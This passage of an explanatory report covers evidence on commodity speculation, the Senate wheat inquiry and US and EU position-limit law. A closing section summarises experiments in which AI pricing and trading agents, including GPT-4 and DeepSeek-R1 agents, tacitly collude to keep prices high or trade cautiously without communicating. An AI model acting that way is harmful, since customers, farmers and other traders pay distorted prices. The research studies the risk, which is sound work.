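There is more agreement about price levels than one would expect from the public debate. Braunschweig, who wants tighter rules, writes that nobody who has studied the subject seriously claims that speculation is the cause of the price rises. The dispute is over whether it added to them, and by how much. Price levels are also the one outcome for which Haase and colleagues found that using direct measures of speculation did not make the findings more favourable to speculators. The studies in all three reviews came out before the price rises of 2022 and 2026.

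On volatility, the reviews lean more clearly towards no effect or a calming one. Hochschule Luzern reports that the calming effect was strongest in corn, sugar and wheat, while some studies found slightly larger price swings in meat and coffee. The Granger studies were too varied to compare easily, so Haase, Seiler Zimmermann and Zimmermann (2017) set out to apply one consistent method in *Commodity Returns and Their Volatility in Relation to Speculation*. Their analysis covered 28 commodities from January 2006 to March 2015, and the university again reports meat as the exception. Speculation explained at most 8% of the effects on price and volatility, and usually much less.

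It is still unclear why speculation and calm markets go together. Speculators may steady prices by taking the other side of hedgers' trades, or they may trade more when they expect prices to be steady. These results also cover speculators in general, so a calming effect from other speculators could hide a harmful one from index funds.

The reviews contain the least evidence on co-movement, the tendency of different commodities' prices to rise and fall together. Haase and colleagues included studies of spillovers from one market to another, but Will and colleagues concentrated on price levels and volatility, and Wimmer and colleagues on returns, volatility and spreads. The evidence on co-movement therefore comes mainly from individual studies, such as those by Tang and Xiong and by Bicchetti and Maystre, which disagree about which class of traders was responsible.

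## Official inquiries and the legal burden of proof

A US Senate subcommittee was much more certain than most academic reviewers that index traders had done harm. In June 2009 it found that their purchases of Chicago wheat futures amounted to excessive speculation and had hurt farmers, grain merchants and bakers. It urged the futures regulator, the CFTC, to limit how much wheat these traders could hold. Eleven years later the CFTC's five commissioners were still arguing about whether the law required them to show that such limits were needed.

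### The Senate's finding on wheat

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by the Democrat Carl Levin and the Republican Tom Coburn, spent a year on the inquiry. Its staff examined millions of trading records from the CFTC and from the exchanges in Chicago, Kansas City and Minneapolis, and interviewed traders and analysts. They chose wheat because it had detailed data on index trading, index traders held a large share of the market, and its prices had behaved strangely, according to the subcommittee's *Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On Excessive Speculation in the Wheat Market*. Wheat was therefore one of the most likely places to find harm, and the result may not apply to other crops.

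Index traders' holdings grew from about 30,000 wheat contracts in 2004 to 220,000 in 2008. The subcommittee compared this growth with the gap between the futures price and the cash price on the day a contract expires. The two prices should be almost equal that day, because a trader who still holds the contract can take delivery, but in Chicago wheat they had stopped converging. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, confirmed the problem in his testimony (Gensler 2009, *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*), though his figures, which used cash prices in the delivery city of Toledo, were different.

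| Year | Average gap, Senate subcommittee | Average gap at Toledo, CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $0.13 | $0.05 |
| 2006 | $0.34 | $0.47 |
| 2007 | $0.60 | $0.24 |
| 2008 | $1.53 | $1.07 |

The subcommittee concluded that index traders as a group were a major cause of the gap. It worded its findings to match the federal law on speculation, saying that the traders had contributed to "unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in futures prices and so placed an undue burden on commerce. It officially attributed the harm to the traders as a class and did not accuse any single trader of causing the gap.

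### Failed hedges rather than expensive bread

A gap between futures and cash prices when a contract expires is a different harm from high food prices. Suppose a grain elevator buys wheat for $6.00 a bushel and hedges by selling a futures contract at $6.05. By the time the contract expires, the cash price has risen to $7.00 and the futures price to $8.07. The elevator has gained $1.00 a bushel on the grain and lost $2.02 on the futures. Despite the hedge, it has a net loss of $5,100 on one 5,000-bushel contract.

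The miller who buys that wheat pays the cash price of $7.00, and would have paid nothing extra if index traders had pushed up only the futures price. A wide gap between futures and cash prices therefore suggests that part of any rise in futures prices never reached wheat buyers. Levin argued that consumers would pay in the end, because grain firms would pass on the cost of failed hedges and of the larger cash deposits that exchanges demand when futures prices rise. But the subcommittee's figures on the gap do not measure the price of bread.

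The federal crop insurance programme uses futures prices in its formulas, so the subcommittee also warned that inflated futures prices could raise premiums, which farmers and taxpayers share, and distort the payments farmers receive after a bad harvest.

### The exchange's reply

Charles Carey, vice-chairman of CME Group, responded for the Chicago exchange in July 2009. In *Written Testimony of Charles P. Carey* (Carey, 2009), he recalled that he was at first inclined to believe customers who blamed index traders, and that the exchange arranged for an outside analysis. He came to think he had confused correlation with cause. He complained that the Senate report contained no statistical test and relied on charts showing index traders' share of the market growing as the gap widened.

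His figures on holdings are stronger evidence than the general point about correlation. Index traders held 222,593 long contracts in May 2006 and 226,118 in March 2008, so their position hardly changed while the gap grew severalfold. If the size of their holdings determined the gap, most of the widening should have come before mid-2006. Index holdings might still have been a necessary condition that became harmful only after something else changed, but then their growth does not explain why the gap grew.

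Carey also objected that many of the staff's charts calculated the gap using a national average cash price, although the futures price follows the price of wheat at the cheapest place where sellers may deliver it. This objection casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence, because the gap still passed a dollar in 2008 in the CFTC's Toledo figures, which don't use the national average.

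Some of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that Chicago wheat futures had kept their usual price relationship with Kansas City futures, which had relatively little index trading. He thought index buying in Chicago should have disturbed that relationship. But buyers can partly switch between the two kinds of wheat, so index buying in Chicago could have raised both prices. He also argued that traders who sold to index funds would soon have gone broke if index buying had kept prices too high. Yet many of the people the subcommittee described were sellers who had lost money on their hedges. The exchange also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it earns fees from trading.

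### How a storage fee can separate the two prices

Index buying alone cannot keep the futures price above the cash price on the day a contract expires. If wheat costs $7.00 at the elevator and the expiring futures price is $8.07, anyone able to deliver could buy the wheat, sell the futures and keep the difference. Index traders with CFTC-approved exemptions also could not carry the exempted positions into the delivery month. Something must therefore have kept delivery from bringing the two prices together.

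Irwin (2009), in *Speculation in Commodity Markets*, found the cause in the exchange's delivery rules. A trader who takes delivery of Chicago wheat receives a certificate for grain from an approved warehouse. The holder can redeem it for wheat or keep it indefinitely, paying a storage fee that the exchange sets. Until July 2009 the fee was 5 cents a bushel a month.

Suppose storing wheat at the market rate costs 11 cents a bushel each month, and a trader who holds a certificate instead saves 6 cents of that. If the trader expects to keep the certificate for ten months, it is worth up to 60 cents a bushel more than the wheat, ignoring interest. The futures contract delivers the certificate, so at expiry the futures price can be 60 cents above the cash price without anyone making a mistake. Nobody collects the wheat, so deliveries add nothing to demand in the cash market.

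Irwin tested a related prediction. Holding certificates is more attractive when the next futures contract costs much more than the expiring one. He measured this as

percentage of full carry = (next contract's price − expiring contract's price) ÷ (storage fee + interest) × 100

If the next contract costs 12 cents more and the storage fee and interest come to 15 cents, the market is at 80% of full carry. From 2000 to 2009, the gap at Toledo tended to be wide when carry was above about 80% and narrow when carry was lower. The pattern also appeared in 2000 and 2001, before index funds were major participants, though the gaps were much smaller then.

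The subcommittee blamed index traders for the high carry itself, arguing that their monthly rolls lowered the price of the expiring contract relative to the next. Irwin found that the gap between the two prices widened on the five days when index funds usually roll, but that most or all of the increase disappeared over the next four business days. The gap had also widened on those days in the 1990s, because many other traders roll at the same time. This is good evidence against a lasting effect from the roll, but weaker evidence against an effect from the hundreds of thousands of contracts that index traders held between rolls. Those holdings could have kept later prices high without producing any change within a 13-day window.

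The two explanations are compatible. Cheap certificates could have allowed a gap to open, and index traders' demand for later contracts could have widened it. Comparisons with other crops do not show how much each contributed. Carey noted that corn and soybeans had many index traders but no significant convergence problem, although Gensler thought there had been milder problems. But index positions were far larger relative to the crop in wheat. In mid-2008 they covered about 1 billion bushels, nearly three times the 360 million bushels of soft red winter wheat that US farmers had harvested the year before. Wheat also had the weakest delivery system of the three. Approved delivery warehouses shipped an average of 28 million bushels of wheat a year from 2000 to 2008, compared with 260 million of corn and 170 million of soybeans.

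A change to the storage fee offers a better test because it does not restrict index traders. The exchange added delivery locations on 1 July 2009 and, starting on 18 July, raised the fee to 8 cents for part of the year. The gap at Toledo was still 83 cents when the July contract expired, which Gensler called unacceptable. That contract had stopped trading before the higher fee took effect, so the result is evidence that the new locations were not a quick fix, but it is little evidence about the fee.

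Irwin admitted he was puzzled that large grain companies such as Cargill had not sold more delivery certificates at such high prices, since they could create them almost at will. Part of the answer may lie in his own explanation. A company that issues a certificate has to store the grain at the low official fee for as long as the holder chooses, so part of the high price is payment for cheap storage.

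### A limit on each trader is not a limit on the class

The CFTC's standard limit allowed a speculator to hold 6,500 Chicago wheat contracts across all delivery months. The agency had exempted some index traders, treating a bank's index swaps as a risk that the bank could hedge, much as a miller hedges the cost of wheat. The subcommittee reported that this let some of them hold 10,000, 26,000 or 53,000 contracts. It recommended ending the exemptions and, if the price problems continued, lowering the limit for index traders to 5,000.

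According to Carey's data, the ten largest index traders in wheat held 162,932 of the class's 182,479 contracts on 7 July 2009. The change would have limited them to 6,500 each, or 65,000 in total, so they would initially have had to sell about 98,000.

The effect might not have lasted, because a limit per trader restricts the size of each position but not the number of traders. Thirty-four banks and funds with 6,500 contracts each could together hold slightly more than the 220,000 that the subcommittee objected to. Pension funds could have spread their swaps over more banks, though finding so many would have taken time and money. Masters and White had proposed a single limit on the combined holdings of all index traders, which would have restricted the class directly, but the subcommittee did not take up that idea.

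### What other official bodies found

Carey listed studies by the CFTC, the Government Accountability Office, and private and university economists that, by his account, found that index traders did not cause higher prices or volatility. He complained that the subcommittee had cited none of them.

The CFTC's economists could use its confidential position records for such studies. Writing for the agency in 2009, Büyükşahin and Harris found that crude oil price changes came before changes in speculators' positions, with "little or no feedback in the reverse direction". Brian Quintenz cited their work in the 2020 *Supporting Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz Regarding Position Limits for Derivatives*. The Senate subcommittee had reached the opposite conclusion about oil in 2006, when it attributed an estimated $20 of the $70 price of a barrel to index trading.

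The subcommittee and the CFTC disagreed even with better records, partly because they used them differently. The subcommittee used confidential records mainly to establish who held which positions, then inferred the effect from timing and interviews. The CFTC's economists tested whether positions predicted later prices, a method that can miss an immediate effect. The UN trade body UNCTAD, which published some of the research on self-generated price changes, relied on exchange data that did not identify traders.

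Gensler took a middle position in 2009. He called the Senate report a significant contribution and listed index trading, the contract's design and the large carry as possible factors, but noted that people in the market disagreed about which were causes and which were effects. In the meantime, he promised better data, with separate weekly figures for swap dealers and for professionally managed funds, and quarterly figures on index investment. This addressed the subcommittee's complaint that it had too little data on index trading in oil and other non-farm commodities to repeat its analysis for them.

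### What the 1936 law asked the regulator to find

Under the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, excessive speculation that causes sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes in prices is an undue burden on interstate commerce. The Act instructs the regulator to set such trading limits "as the Commission finds are necessary" to reduce or prevent that burden. Those words led to most of the later legal dispute. Congress had decided that excessive speculation could do harm, but it was less clear what the regulator had to find before limiting trading in a particular crop.

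The wording also raises an economic problem, because calling a price change unwarranted requires an estimate of the warranted price. Economists need that same missing price to measure a class's effect. Gensler told the Senate that it was not the CFTC's job to decide whether prices were too high or too low. The agency could avoid that question as long as nobody asked it to prove that speculators had distorted a price.

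For many years, regulators did not have to offer much proof to limit speculation. The first limits, set in 1938, capped a speculator's position in a grain at 2 million bushels, or 400 contracts of today's size. The order stated that larger positions tended to cause sudden and unreasonable price changes and that a limit was necessary. The regulator later set limits for cotton, eggs, lard and, in 1956, onions. Congress banned onion futures two years later.

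The Hunt brothers tested this practice in court in the 1970s, before their silver venture, after the regulator accused them of exceeding its limit of 3 million bushels of soybeans. They argued that the regulator had never analysed how changes in large traders' positions affected soybean prices. The appeals court upheld the limit in 1979 and found ample evidence for it. Dan Berkovitz, a CFTC commissioner, describes that evidence in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Proposed Rule*. When the regulator raised the limit in 1971 from 2 million bushels, it relied on a principle from its earlier orders that large speculators' net trades are more likely to move prices as those trades grow. Its study of trading from 1966 to 1969 had found no undue price swings when individual traders traded more.

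That evidence concerned single large traders, whom position limits are designed to control. Two brothers who own a large part of the soybean market can squeeze other traders, but forty funds with modest positions cannot do so separately. The old orders contained no theory about what such funds might do together.

After the silver crisis of 1979 and 1980, the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits on every futures contract that had no federal limit. It did not make a separate finding for each commodity, because it reasoned that Congress had already judged excessive speculation harmful and that no market has unlimited capacity to absorb large positions.

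### The Dodd-Frank Act and a reluctant vote

Congress returned to position limits in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Under the act, the CFTC "shall" establish limits "as appropriate", within 180 days for energy and metals and 270 days for farm goods. The limits had to follow the "standards" of the 1936 paragraph, but Congress did not specify whether those standards required the CFTC to find that a limit was necessary.

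The CFTC decided that they did not. Its 2011 rule set limits for 28 commodities on the ground that Congress had left it no choice. Close to delivery, a trader could hold up to a quarter of the estimated supply available for delivery. For later months, in markets that had no federal limit before, the cap was 10% of the first 25,000 open contracts and 2.5% of the rest. A market with 400,000 open contracts would have had a limit of

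0.10 × 25,000 + 0.025 × 375,000 = 11,875 contracts

The commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. Michael Dunn voted for it because he thought the law required it, but he said that nobody had shown the agency any reliable economic analysis that excessive speculation was affecting its markets or that limits would prevent it. He feared that limits were at best "a cure for a disease that does not exist".

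Jill Sommers, one of the two opponents, expected the rule to hurt hedgers most and perhaps to raise the cost of food and energy. Scott O'Malia, the other, objected that the agency had never defined how much speculation was excessive or offered data showing that speculation at that level threatened prices. He argued that without such a definition, the public could not comment meaningfully on the rule.

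### The court strikes down the rule

Two financial trade groups, led by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), sued. In September 2012, Judge Robert Wilkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the limits in his *Memorandum Opinion*.

Wilkins held that the 1936 paragraph plainly requires the regulator to find that limits are necessary before it imposes them. He relied on the wording, a 1935 congressional explanation of the bill that referred to a finding of a burden on commerce, and the agency's 45 years of making such findings. But he thought the law as amended in 2010 was ambiguous about whether the new limits needed the same finding. American courts at the time usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Wilkins could not defer to the CFTC because it had insisted that the law was clear and so had never used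 its judgment to choose between the two readings. He sent the rule back so that the agency could make that choice.

The judge did not decide whether speculators had raised any price, or whether limits on the 28 commodities were necessary, since the CFTC had not tried to show that they were. He also accepted that the agency may act to prevent harm and need not find that excessive speculation already exists. The agency can therefore base a necessity finding on a forecast, without blaming anyone for a past price spike. This is a much lighter burden than the one Masters and the Senate subcommittee had taken on.

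According to Skadden's *Court Vacates CFTC Position Limit Rules* (2012), the court left open the possibility that the CFTC could set limits without finding them necessary, provided that it reached that reading of the law through its own reasoning. The agency appealed, and its brief (CFTC (2013)) records that the appeals court let Levin join as a friend of the court on behalf of a group of senators. The CFTC then published a new proposal in 2013 and two more in 2016, but adopted none of them.

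### The 2020 rule

The CFTC finally adopted limits in October 2020, again by three votes to two. Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives* lists Chairman Heath Tarbert, Quintenz and Dawn Stump in favour, and Berkovitz and Rostin Behnam against. This time the majority held that the law does require a necessity finding, and made one for 25 commodities. Nine were farm contracts that had been under federal limits for decades, including corn, soybeans and all three kinds of US wheat futures. The other 16 came under them for the first time.

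The majority offered several arguments for its reading of the law. Quintenz argued that if Congress had wanted limits on everything, it would have had little reason to refer to the old paragraph and its standards. When the CFTC proposed the rule, Stump noted that Congress could simply have deleted the requirement to find necessity (*Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Proposed Rule*). Tarbert warned that a mandate for all commodities would force the agency to evaluate thousands of contracts (*Opening Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rule*, 2020). He compared position limits to a medicine with side effects and the necessity finding to a doctor's prescription.

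A regulator would normally want evidence of harm or risk before intervening, and Quintenz did not think the research clearly provided it. He described sceptics who saw no excessive speculation in US markets, economists who attributed sudden price changes to supply and demand, and others who thought outsized positions could make price swings worse. He quoted the CFTC's own 2013 remark that the academic studies showed "a demonstrable lack of consensus".

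The finding did not depend on resolving that dispute. Quintenz supported limits for the 25 contracts because they were important to the markets in physical goods, they were actively traded, and the goods were important to the national economy. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) gives a similar reason in its opening, that excessive speculation in contracts critical to pricing and distributing a commodity could have a particularly acute effect on commerce. These are reasons to think a disruption would be costly, but they do not show how likely one is or how much of the damage a limit would prevent.

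The federal limits for the 16 new commodities also address a different harm. They apply only in the "spot month", the period just before delivery, when a trader with a very large position can corner the market because sellers have little time to find more of the commodity to deliver. Index traders have normally rolled into later contracts by then, so the new limits hardly affect them. The necessity finding for those contracts therefore neither supports nor contradicts the Masters hypothesis.

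Quintenz said explicitly that limits should not be used against long price rises. He gave the example of palladium, whose price rose 76% between the start of 2018 and the end of 2019 even though the exchange had cut its spot-month limit four times since 2014, from 650 contracts to 50. This is weak evidence about speculation in general, because a spot-month limit does not restrict what traders hold in later months, and a shortage of palladium could have led to both the lower limit and the higher price.

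Changes to the nine older farm contracts, where limits also cover later months, affected index traders more. The rule ended the exemptions for purely financial risks from January 2023, which is close to what the Senate subcommittee had asked for in 2009. But it also raised the limits. For corn, the proposal increased the limit across all months from 33,000 contracts to 57,800. Tarbert explained that the number of open contracts in many grain markets had doubled or tripled, and that the new limits were the same share of the market as the 2011 limits. A limit set this way does little to restrain a growing class of traders, because their own buying adds to open contracts and so helps to raise the limit.

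### Berkovitz's dissent

Berkovitz set out the opposing case in January 2020, when the CFTC proposed the rule. He argued that Congress had already found excessive speculation to be a burden on commerce and had ordered limits to prevent it. In his view, the regulator had to decide only how high the limits should be. Congress had acted soon after oil reached $147 a barrel, and he thought it implausible that it had meant to make limits harder to impose, especially since it used words such as "shall" and "required" and set deadlines measured in months.

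Berkovitz read the history differently from the majority. Wilkins and Quintenz saw decades of necessity findings, but he saw orders that merely recited the words of the law before setting a limit. The 1938 order supports both readings, because it states that a limit is necessary but does so in one sentence covering several grains. If that sentence counts as a finding, the requirement is real but easy to meet.

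Berkovitz thought the CFTC should still need evidence to act. A separate law, the Administrative Procedure Act, allows courts to overturn any rule that is arbitrary or capricious. Under his reading, the CFTC would have to show that it had considered the relevant facts and chosen sensible limits, but not prove for each commodity that speculation threatened prices.

Berkovitz most sharply criticised the evidence the majority proposed to use. The majority justified limits on cocoa futures partly on the grounds that the United States had exported $799 million worth of chocolate and similar confectionery in 2010. It excluded aluminium, lead, lumber and ethanol from the limits because traders held fewer open contracts in them than in oats. Berkovitz replied that neither fact had any bearing on whether speculators might distort a price. He expected a court to reject the finding unless the CFTC substantially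 improved it.

Berkovitz was less careful with the economic research. He wrote that there was "solid evidence" that index investment can raise commodity prices, and cited Tang and Xiong. They had found that the prices of indexed commodities moved more closely with oil, not that those commodities cost more. He also relied on the case of Amaranth, a hedge fund that collapsed in 2006 and had at one point held about 100,000 natural gas contracts, equal to about 5% of a year's US consumption. Amaranth is a good reason to limit positions in later months as well as the spot month. But it was one very large trader, so its case is not evidence that many index traders together raise prices.

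### Limits in the European Union

The European Union started with the kind of general mandate that the CFTC had claimed in 2011. Its MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, required national regulators to set a position limit for every commodity derivative traded on an EU exchange, whether or not they had found that the contract needed one. The limits covered later delivery months as well as the spot month.

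In 2021 the EU narrowed its position-limit requirement to farm commodities and to other contracts with enough open positions to count as significant or critical. In both systems, a market's importance now determines which energy and metal contracts need limits. They differ more on food, because EU regulators must set limits for every farm contract regardless of its size, while the CFTC must find that limits are necessary before it adds another crop to its list.

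## What has been observed when many AI agents share a market

Researchers can put AI agents in a simulated market, change one thing about them and run it again. Nobody could test the effect of index traders on food prices in 2008 this way. In such experiments, pricing agents have kept prices well above the competitive level without communicating. The effect often shrinks or disappears when there are more agents, or when the agents have different goals or information. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both used pricing software.

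### Programs that punished price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sells a product that costs 1 to make and chooses one of 15 prices every round, based only on what both sellers charged the round before. If both sellers charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can earn more in a single round by charging something else. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

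The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error that is much older than language models. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, it updates the score of the price it has just tried:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + 0.95 × best score available next round)

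In the main experiment, the latest result counted for 15% of the new score (α = 0.15). The discount factor of 0.95 gave profits in the next round almost as much weight as current profits. Each program started by picking prices at random and gradually picked the highest-scoring price more often, without being instructed to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

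The average gain over 1,000 runs was 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. In this market a seller earns about 0.22 a round under competition and about 0.34 under monopoly, so the programs earned about 0.32. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, typically by 10% to 20%, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost money by cutting its price. When the programs had no access to earlier prices, and so could not respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers who have made no agreement keep prices high because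 each would lose from the other's response to a price cut.

This is strong evidence that a class of pricing programs can do harm in a simple market. But the programs learned very slowly. With one typical group of settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take 97 years in a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices in the experiment began to rise much earlier, though.

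Later experiments found that many other learning programs do compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard programs in a market with two identical products, where every customer buys the cheaper one. They matched each program with every other and with a copy of itself, making 28 pairs. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the pairs were at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception was two copies of a program called UCB, which kept prices close to the maximum.

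Collusion is hard in such a market because a tiny price cut wins all the customers. But PPO, a more modern trial-and-error program than Q-learning, also moved towards competitive prices when the products differed, as they did in the 2020 experiment. Programs that learn for themselves therefore do not always collude, even with only two sellers.

### Sellers built on language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can start setting prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used much the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, but with two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with the notes it had written to itself in the previous round.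 The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a computer program.

The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions. The first version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Neither version asked for high prices, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first version, and profits came close to those of a monopoly.

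Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided price cuts. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. With three different sentences tested in about 3,000 situations, the agents set substantially higher prices. Because everything else stayed the same, the test shows that the sentences caused the increase. It does not show that concern about price wars accounted for most of the original price rise. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, though an agent could express the same concern in other words.

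The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and in auctions where the agents bid. Collusion among bidders lowers the price, so if grain buyers used such agents to bid for crops, farmers could be the ones harmed.

Experiments with simulated marketplaces suggest further kinds of harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models, each able to sell several products, divided the markets between them without communicating directly. It also cites work by Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Both groups contributed to the harm in that case, so dividing responsibility between them would be as hard as dividing it for a price rise that index traders started and trend followers enlarged.

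### What happens when the sellers differ

Most early experiments used identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different software, data and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to focus on immediate profit.

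| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
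| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents in patience or data reduced the price rise by half or more. For example, an agent that cannot see its competitor's past prices has trouble noticing and responding to a price cut. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle than two models of equal size.

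The figure for three sellers is surprisingly high, possibly because the competitive price is usually lower with three sellers than with two, so the same price is a larger percentage above it. With five sellers, collusion almost disappeared. These results suggest that lasting collusion is less likely in a market with dozens of independent sellers than in one with two or three. A farmer with only two grain elevators nearby faces something closer to the two-agent case, even though thousands of people trade wheat futures.

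Differences between agents don't always protect customers. Fish and colleagues report that their agents still kept prices high when the two firms used different pricing algorithms. The two research groups varied different things, so a regulator would need to know how firms differ before relying on those differences to prevent collusion.

Agents with the same model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets them up. Bichler and colleagues tested two setups in the market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. When two agents saw a full record of recent prices, including the competitor's, and set a price each round, they kept prices high. When two agents instead received a summary and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each possible price, they moved towards the competitive price.

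When Bichler and colleagues mixed different arrangements, one agent sometimes set a very high price and the other learned to charge somewhat less. The first agent occasionally lowered its price for a short time to win back some customers. An observer who saw this undercutting might think the market was competitive, although both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs to know how a firm deploys an agent, as well as which model and instructions it uses.

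### The comparison with human sellers

These experiments compare prices with a theoretical competitive price. But without AI agents, people would set the prices, and people collude too. Calvano and colleagues cite early laboratory research that found tacit collusion was common between two human sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more. Some later experiments found more tacit collusion in groups of three and four.

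If two human sellers would charge 10% more than the competitive price and two AI agents would charge 22% more, the agents' effect would be 12 percentage points, not 22. A study by Han, Huffman and Liu, which Fish and colleagues discuss, suggests that the size of the effect also depends on which people the agents replace. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others more often undercut competitors and set off price wars. The experiments with AI agents show that they can produce harmful prices, but do not measure how much worse those prices would be than the ones people set.

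### Traders that hold back

Sellers choose their own prices, but traders in a futures market affect the price through what they buy and sell. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this kind of market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using two Q-learning programs that are given an asset's true value and trade with others who are not. If the programs buy heavily after good news, the price rises quickly and they make little profit. They can earn more if both buy less.

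Their model gives the order each informed trader would place. With *I* informed traders, λ as the amount one unit of buying moves the price, and *gap* as the difference between the true value and the usual price,

order when competing = gap ÷ [(*I* + 1) × λ]

order when fully colluding = gap ÷ (2 × *I* × λ)

With two traders, competition moves the price on average two-thirds of the way from its usual level to the new value, and full collusion moves it halfway. Suppose wheat usually trades at $6.00 and both programs have information that it is now worth $6.60. The price would average $6.40 under competition and $6.30 under full collusion. In simulations with little random buying and selling by other traders, the programs gained about 75% of the extra profit available from full collusion. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which corresponds to a price of about $6.35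 in the wheat example.

One way the two programs earned extra profit was by responding to each other when random trading was low. If the price moved unusually far, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which lowered their profits and so discouraged either from buying too much. When Dou and colleagues stopped the programs from seeing past prices, the extra profit disappeared.

When random trading was high, the programs still traded cautiously, even though they did not respond to each other. A program might buy heavily on good news just as other traders happened to buy, and lose money because the price rose too far. It then gave heavy buying a low score and rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the loss was bad luck. Both programs separately learned the same overcautious strategy. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it shows that agents can cause collective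 harm without coordinating.

The harm differs from the one Masters described. These traders keep the price too low after good news about an asset's value and too high after bad news, so they do not raise it on average. If such programs knew about a failed wheat harvest before others did, they would delay part of the price rise rather than cause an unjustified one. Millers and farmers would still suffer if they planned around a price that did not yet reflect the shortage.

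The simulations needed from 20 million to about 50 billion rounds to settle, and all the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. They are evidence that AI traders can distort prices, but not that any have done so in a real market. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, also objects to the word "collusion", because the researchers themselves say the programs had no agreement or intent. His objection matters much more for a legal accusation of conspiracy than for a claim about a class, which concerns whether the traders together made the outcome worse.

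### Why a shared model could make agents act together

When many agents make independent mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out. One agent buys too much wheat while another buys too little. Agents built on the same model may misread the same crop report in the same way, and then their mistakes add up. If *N* agents each make an error of typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical size of the total error is

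*s* × √[*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ]

For 100 agents that each typically buy or sell 10 contracts too many, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 contracts |
| 0.1 | 330 contracts |
| 0.5 | 711 contracts |
| 1 | 1,000 contracts |

A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the total error. With 10,000 agents, the same correlation would make the total error about 32 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Testing agents one at a time would miss this danger, because each agent's own error is the same size in every row.

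A shared model can also help agents coordinate, because each responds to a price cut as the other would. Dou and colleagues think this could happen in finance if trading firms build on similar models, and compare it to a cartel in which competitors coordinate through the same supplier. They add that traders might keep using similar, simple algorithms because a better one would set off a race that wiped out everyone's profits. This is less convincing, since the first firm to adopt the better algorithm could profit until the others caught up.

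The pricing experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether similar agents set higher prices. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two matching agents, but only 2% to 8% above it when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program. The larger and smaller models that colluded were both versions of DeepSeek-R1, so their collusion is little evidence of how models from different companies would behave. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, the agents' behaviour changed with the set-up, which shows that sharing a model is not enough to produce high prices.

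None of these experiments measures how often models make the same mistake independently, because the agents could respond to the market they shared. To measure this directly, researchers would ask each model the same questions separately and count how often the models gave the same wrong answer. Matching trades in a real market would not be enough to show independent shared mistakes, since agents with unrelated models might all be responding to the same news.

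### Petrol stations in Germany

Some companies already use language models to set prices. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Keppo and colleagues think these uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the best evidence on real prices comes from older software.

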